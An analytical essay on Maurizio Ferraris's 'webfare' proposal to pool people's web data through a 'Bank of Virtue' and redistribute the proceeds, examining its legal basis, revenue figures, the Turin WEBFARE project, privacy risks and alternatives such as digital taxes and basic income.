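In the manifesto, Ferraris raises the problem that automation brings more goods and fewer jobs. If consumers have no wages, "the system collapses", unless consumption itself produces new value that can replace those wages. For example, a furniture company that replaces a hundred employees with machines saves their wages and loses a hundred potential customers, too few to make much difference to its sales. But if every company does the same, warehouses fill up with cheap furniture that the people who used to make it can't afford.

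The collapse doesn't follow so directly, because the wages that workers lose go to owners as profit or to customers as lower prices, and the owners can spend or invest their share. An economy could run for a long time on luxury spending, such as yachts, and investment, such as data centres. It would be grossly unequal and probably sluggish, since rich people save a larger share of their income. Employment in Italy and the EU is still forecast to grow, so the problem remains hypothetical for now, except for people who can't find a first job.

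The more awkward difficulty is within Ferraris's own argument. He says that even people with little schooling will be safe from "being scrapped", because every human being consumes, and consumption recorded on the web has value. But an advertiser pays to know about people who can buy things. A pizzeria has little interest in someone who searches for one at midnight but can't afford a pizza. The value of that person's data falls just when they need it to replace their wages. Ferraris can answer that records of behaviour also help to train machines, however poor the people who produced them. In that case, the training value alone would have to cover most of what the wages used to pay for.

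## Webfare: sharing the value of human data

Using recorded behaviour to make up for lost wages requires access to the records, and platforms hold most of them. In the manifesto, Ferraris explains that free services draw people online, where they do more or less what they would have done anyway, such as looking for a restaurant, arguing or passing the time. Platforms gain value from this activity by recording it, though nobody pays for it. Ferraris calls this mobilization. It takes no talent, and people can do it lying on the sofa. Even someone who writes nonsense all day leaves syntactic data, the automatic trail of clicks and pauses.

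Platforms use the trail for profiling and automation. Profiling means comparing one person's trail with millions of others to predict what that person will do. Ferraris supposes that an American platform would use the flat-earther's searches to sell him books, while a Chinese one would use them to send him to a re-education camp. Automation can use voice recordings, as dictation software does, but also other data, such as the answers people give when a website asks them to prove they are human by picking out the traffic lights in a photograph. Those answers can improve image recognition. As Ferraris pointed out in 2021, users own their data only formally, since they can't compare them with other people's, have no tools for turning them into information and can't resell them.

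Ferraris has never quite settled whether mobilization is work. In the manifesto he is willing to call it work "for the moment". In a La Stampa interview on 12 November 2025, quoted by Politecnico di Torino, he said that people produce value on the web mainly by consuming and not by working. Five days later, he called data "a form of work" in Politecnico di Torino's press release *Trasformare i dati del web in un nuovo bene comune* (2025). The word matters because workers usually expect pay for what they do. If clicking is work, the people who click most should get the most, but Ferraris wants to give the most to those in greatest need.

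### Why Ferraris rejects "data is the new oil"

The slogan "data is the new oil" dates from 2006, and Ferraris thinks it misleading for two reasons. Oil burns once, whereas people can share and reuse data as often as they like. And the organisms that became oil are dead and can't ask for it back, whereas the people who produce data are alive and can. He thinks the value of data belongs to humanity as a whole rather than to each person separately, because one person's data are worth little until a platform compares them with everybody else's.

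That last step needs more support than Ferraris gives it. Norwegians didn't make the oil under the North Sea, yet their state taxes it heavily and saves the proceeds for everyone. A society can decide to share wealth that none of its members produced, so Ferraris could reach his conclusion without appealing to who produced the value. If he does rest the claim on that, the platforms have a claim too. He more or less admits this when he writes that the value depends equally on human activity and on the platforms that capture and interpret it. That is a reason to ask for a share, perhaps a large one, but not for the whole. Humanity also can't collect the money itself, so somebody has to do it on its behalf.

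If a bank obtains a copy of Anna's search history, the search engine keeps the original and goes on selling advertisements with it. This suits Ferraris, who wants no expropriation, but it leaves the bank with little to sell that an advertiser can't already get elsewhere.

### How the Bank of Virtue would work

Ferraris's "Bank of Virtue" is an intermediary that manages people's data for social ends. It could be an ordinary bank, a hospital, a university or a cooperative. Suppose Anna has an account at a cooperative bank that decides to become a Bank of Virtue.

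1. **Consent.** Anna authorizes the bank to deal with the platforms for her.
2. **Request.** The bank asks the platforms for copies of her data. It also manages her permissions, so that a platform that wants to go on using her data has to pay the bank.
3. **Pooling.** The bank adds her data to those of its other members, and to what it already knows about her, such as her salary and her mortgage.
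4. **Interpretation.** University researchers help it look for patterns. Ferraris insists on specialists in the subject as well, because he wouldn't want data scientists to run a health service without doctors.
5. **Sale or use.** The bank negotiates access with companies. It can also set up its own platform, where people volunteer data for civic purposes.
6. **Spending.** The proceeds go to people in need, as money, services or training, or to local projects. Anna gets nothing.

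Ferraris thinks pooling data gives small institutions an advantage over the large platforms. A platform has to guess from a customer's clicks that she is short of money, while her bank can look at her balance. He is probably right, which means the scheme's main commercial asset is the information people most expect a bank to keep private.

### What European law allows

The request in step 2 has a legal basis in Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. This article lets people obtain the personal data they have "provided" to a company, in a machine-readable format, and have them sent to another company. It applies when a computer processes the data on the basis of consent or a contract. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities interpreted "provided" broadly to include records of behaviour, such as searches and locations, but not the conclusions a company draws from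 them. Anna can therefore get the list of her searches, but Article 20 doesn't entitle her to the platform's estimate that she will soon be in debt. The transfer also must not harm other people's rights, which complicates transferring her messages because they include Bruno's replies.

Ferraris adds, without naming a law, that since 25 March 2022 users can get syntactic data too. He very probably means the Digital Markets Act, because the EU's Council announced a political agreement on it that day. The act covers only the very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", such as Alphabet and Meta. The first of them have had to comply since March 2024. Gatekeepers must give users, and any third party a user authorizes, free, continuous and real-time access to the data the user generates on the service. This is close to what a Bank of Virtue needs. The Data Act,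 which has applied since September 2025, gives similar rights over data from connected products such as cars and smartwatches, but not over web browsing.

None of these laws makes a platform pay for Anna's permission. The bank could threaten to refuse permission, but a platform can usually manage without Anna, so the threat would work only if a great many people made it together. The bank would also need its own lawful grounds for everything it did with her data, and where it relied on her consent, she could withdraw that consent at any time. European law provides for steps 1 and 2 of Ferraris's plan, except for the payment, and he still has to find the money in step 5.

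### A billion euros from a million people

Ferraris imagines a bank with one million account holders that makes €1 billion a year from their data. If it shared the money among them, each would get €1,000 a year, or less than €100 a month. He would rather the bank gave €10,000 each to 100,000 poor people who have a mobile phone but no bank account, and who open a data account instead. He supposes that most members would be delighted, since they already have money and tend to disapprove of greedy platforms.

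The division is correct, but he doesn't say where the billion comes from. Elsewhere in the manifesto he puts Europe's "digital data economy" at €94 billion in 2019, without giving a source. He describes this figure as covering data from social media, free apps and internet access, but not protected financial records. It comes to about €210 for each of the EU's roughly 447 million residents. The European Commission's 2020 data strategy gives €301 billion for 2018, using a much broader definition that includes knock-on effects in the rest of the economy, but even that is only about €670 each.

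| Assumption | Per member per year | Raised from a million members | People who could get €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraris's example | €1,000 | €1 billion | 100,000 |
| The Commission's broad figure, all of it | €670 | €670 million | 67,000 |
| Ferraris's €94 billion, all of it | €210 | €210 million | 21,000 |
| A tenth of the €94 billion | €21 | €21 million | 2,100 |

His example therefore needs almost five times what the average European would receive if the whole €94 billion went to the people who produced the data, with nothing left for servers or salaries. The last row is only an illustration, but it seems closer to what a new institution could achieve. Ferraris also says that data become more valuable as more people provide them. If so, a bank with a million members should earn less per head than a platform with a billion.

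He can reply that the bank's own financial records would add "much greater market value", and that people with bank accounts interest advertisers more than average. The second point also helps with the penniless person searching for a pizzeria. Hardly anyone would buy that person's clicks, but under this scheme Anna's clicks bring in the money. The scheme depends on many people like Anna having salaries, though, and Ferraris expects automation to reduce their number.

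### From the manifesto to "Comunismo digitale"

Ferraris has since given the idea a bolder name in *Comunismo digitale* ("Digital communism"), subtitled "a political proposal" and published by Einaudi in 2025. According to the blurb reproduced by Politecnico di Torino, the United States protects freedom but leaves the value of data to a very few, while China redistributes that value but limits freedom. Ferraris wants both freedom and redistribution.

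"Tecnosofia" proposes a mild form of communism. According to Politecnico di Torino's summary of a HuffPost article on the book by Stefano da Empoli, participants would voluntarily donate data, and most of the proceeds would go to social purposes. Another reviewer, Gianfranco Cordi, remarked that this revolution needs only a click on an app, not raised fists.

The list of things to pay for has grown, however. In Corriere della Sera on 23 December 2025, Ferraris proposed using data capital to top up pension funds, run an efficient health service without burdening taxpayers, and support people who have lost their jobs but still produce data. Italy alone spends more than €300 billion a year on pensions, over three times his figure for the whole European data economy. Revenue from data could usefully supplement a welfare state's existing funding but could not replace it.

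### What exists in Turin

In the manifesto, Ferraris wrote that Scienza Nuova, the Turin research institute where he is president, was already putting his proposal into practice. The main attempt is WEBFARE, a research project he runs with Tania Cerquitelli, a computer scientist at the Politecnico. Politecnico di Torino announced on 17 November 2025 that Italy's university ministry had given the project €1.53 million. According to Università di Torino's *Web Fairness and Resilience (WEBFARE)*, the project runs from September 2025 to August 2028 and the Politecnico leads it. Ferraris's university gets €38,238, about 2.5 per cent of the grant, which seems sensible because the theory already exists and the remaining work is to build the software.

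The engineers plan a platform with a "data pedigree", a record that lets users trace and check each piece of information they share. They also want to use AI to give more people access to credit and insurance. Politecnico di Torino's *Your social value* mentions credit scoring for precarious workers and lists the national pensions institute INPS and the economy ministry among its partners. Ferraris and Cerquitelli's earlier description, *WEBFARE (FISA 2022)*, gives April 2024 as the project's start date and Cassa Centrale Banca as a partner, a cooperative bank of the kind the manifesto describes.

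The 2025 announcement describes a possible trial modelled on a Swiss pension fund. Members could hand over a "digital twin" of their data, which the fund would market, for example by lending or selling it. The fund would use the income to avoid raising members' contributions. This might be easier to organize than a Bank of Virtue, because members have an obvious reason to take part. But the money would stay with people who already have a supplementary pension, whereas Ferraris said in the same press release that he wanted to distribute it according to need.

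By September 2026 the project had produced papers but, as far as its publications show, no data bank. Politecnico di Torino lists ten recent papers. A few deal with webfare itself, and in another, 202 workers rated 171 workplace tasks to identify those they considered meaningless. Others concern hidden bias in image-recognition models, self-driving cars in bad weather and the surface water of lakes and rivers. None reports a bank with members, a sale of their data or a payment to anyone in need. The project still has two years to run, so this isn't a failure, but it has so far produced no evidence that the scheme can make money.

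### Privacy

Ferraris himself formulates a law that the less privacy there is, the more data platforms collect. It also applies to a Bank of Virtue, which would keep Anna's searches and her bank balance in one place. His answer is consent, and the data pedigree would make that consent more meaningful by showing her where her data went, but it wouldn't protect her from a leak. And if she can trace a record to every buyer, somebody may be able to trace it back to her, unless the engineers find a way to allow the first without the second.

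These problems had already come up in PIMCity, an EU project on personal data markets that ended in 2022 and included the Politecnico in Turin. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a legal study for PIMCity identified risks in trading personal data and an "inevitable encounter" with special categories of data, the legal term for sensitive matters such as health and religion. Withdrawing consent is also hard once a company has trained a model on the data. One of the WEBFARE papers is about making a model "forget" selected material. Its abstract says existing methods tend either to require a lot of resources or to damage the rest of what the model has learned.

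Using the data to help people also carries risks. Suppose an ordinary bank turns Bruno down because he has only had short contracts. His record of paying the phone bill on time might get him a loan, but he might also be refused because he spent forty seconds looking at the interest rate. Insurance is even more delicate, since healthy people subsidize sick ones partly because nobody knows exactly who will fall ill. Cerquitelli's "responsible" algorithms could ignore such information, but the bank would then give up some of the value that was supposed to fund the scheme.

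### Who would join?

Ferraris compares the motive for volunteering data to that behind the *otto per mille*, the 0.8 per cent of income tax that Italians can direct to a church or to the state. Taxpayers owe the same amount whether or not they choose a recipient, yet fewer than half choose one. Sharing one's search history means giving up some privacy and takes at least a little effort. Politecnico di Torino's *PIMCity* project set a target of hundreds of thousands of users for its data market. Ferraris's example needs a million, who would have to join without expecting any money.

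He also argues that in this kind of economy "the free rider is a loser" because data gain value through sharing. Sharing does add value, but a free rider can still benefit from it. If the pension fund earns enough to hold down contributions, a member who kept all their data private also pays less. The fund could reserve the benefit for members who share, but those on tight budgets would then feel pressure to give up their privacy, and the scheme would be less voluntary than he says.

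### What is a click worth to an AI developer?

Ferraris calls the value of data "the big problem". An airline can use data on passengers' behaviour to fill its planes, but it negotiates the price of the data privately with a platform, so nobody else learns what they were worth. He wants a public exchange where supply and demand would set a price. This would probably help with standard products, such as a list of people about to buy a car. Pricing information in general is harder, because buyers can't judge it until they have seen it, and by then they may no longer need to pay for it.

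Each person's contribution is even harder to value when the data are used to train AI. A developer combines data from millions of people, and removing one person's would rarely make a noticeable difference to the model, although there would be no model without the data as a whole. Each contribution is therefore worth almost nothing on its own, while the total is very valuable, which is a good argument for Ferraris's view that people should bargain together.

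Members might not get much for their data. In early 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit then had some 73 million daily users, so Google was paying about 80 cents per user per year. At that price, a million members would raise enough to give $10,000 each to about eighty people. Other buyers would pay as well, and a bank's records might fetch more than forum posts. But Reddit posts are deliberate and semantic, so a language model can learn from them directly, and clicks may well be worth less to its developer. For payments for training data to replace wages, the price would have to rise by several orders of magnitude.

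### Wages for clicks, a tax or a basic income

Paying individuals would at least give them a reason to join. Ferraris rejects this as an "individualistic solution", and by his own figures each person would get little. Payments would also tend to favour the rich, whose attention advertisers value most.

A tax on platforms is a more serious alternative, partly because Ferraris once favoured it himself. According to Pezzano's review of an earlier book of his, webfare then meant a tax on the giants of the web. In the manifesto, Ferraris still regards such taxes as legitimate but thinks that, without a data exchange, governments can't tell how much to charge. But governments can tax revenue without knowing what data are worth, as Italy did when it introduced a 3 per cent tax on certain digital revenues in 2020. A tax is compulsory, so low participation isn't a problem, and nobody has to hand over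 their search history to a bank. Its weakness is political, since governments have to be willing to impose it on powerful foreign companies.

Ferraris would say that a tax only divides existing value, whereas webfare creates new value. This is true if researchers find something in the pooled data that no platform had found, such as an early sign of disease. But if an advertiser moves part of its budget from a platform to a Bank of Virtue, the same money just goes to a different recipient.

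He also prefers webfare to a basic income, which he considers "scattershot" spending. Paying only the poor makes a limited sum go further. But his 100,000 recipients must have a phone and open a data account, so someone too poor to be online, or unwilling to have their life recorded, would get nothing. A basic income would reach both, though it would cost taxpayers much more.
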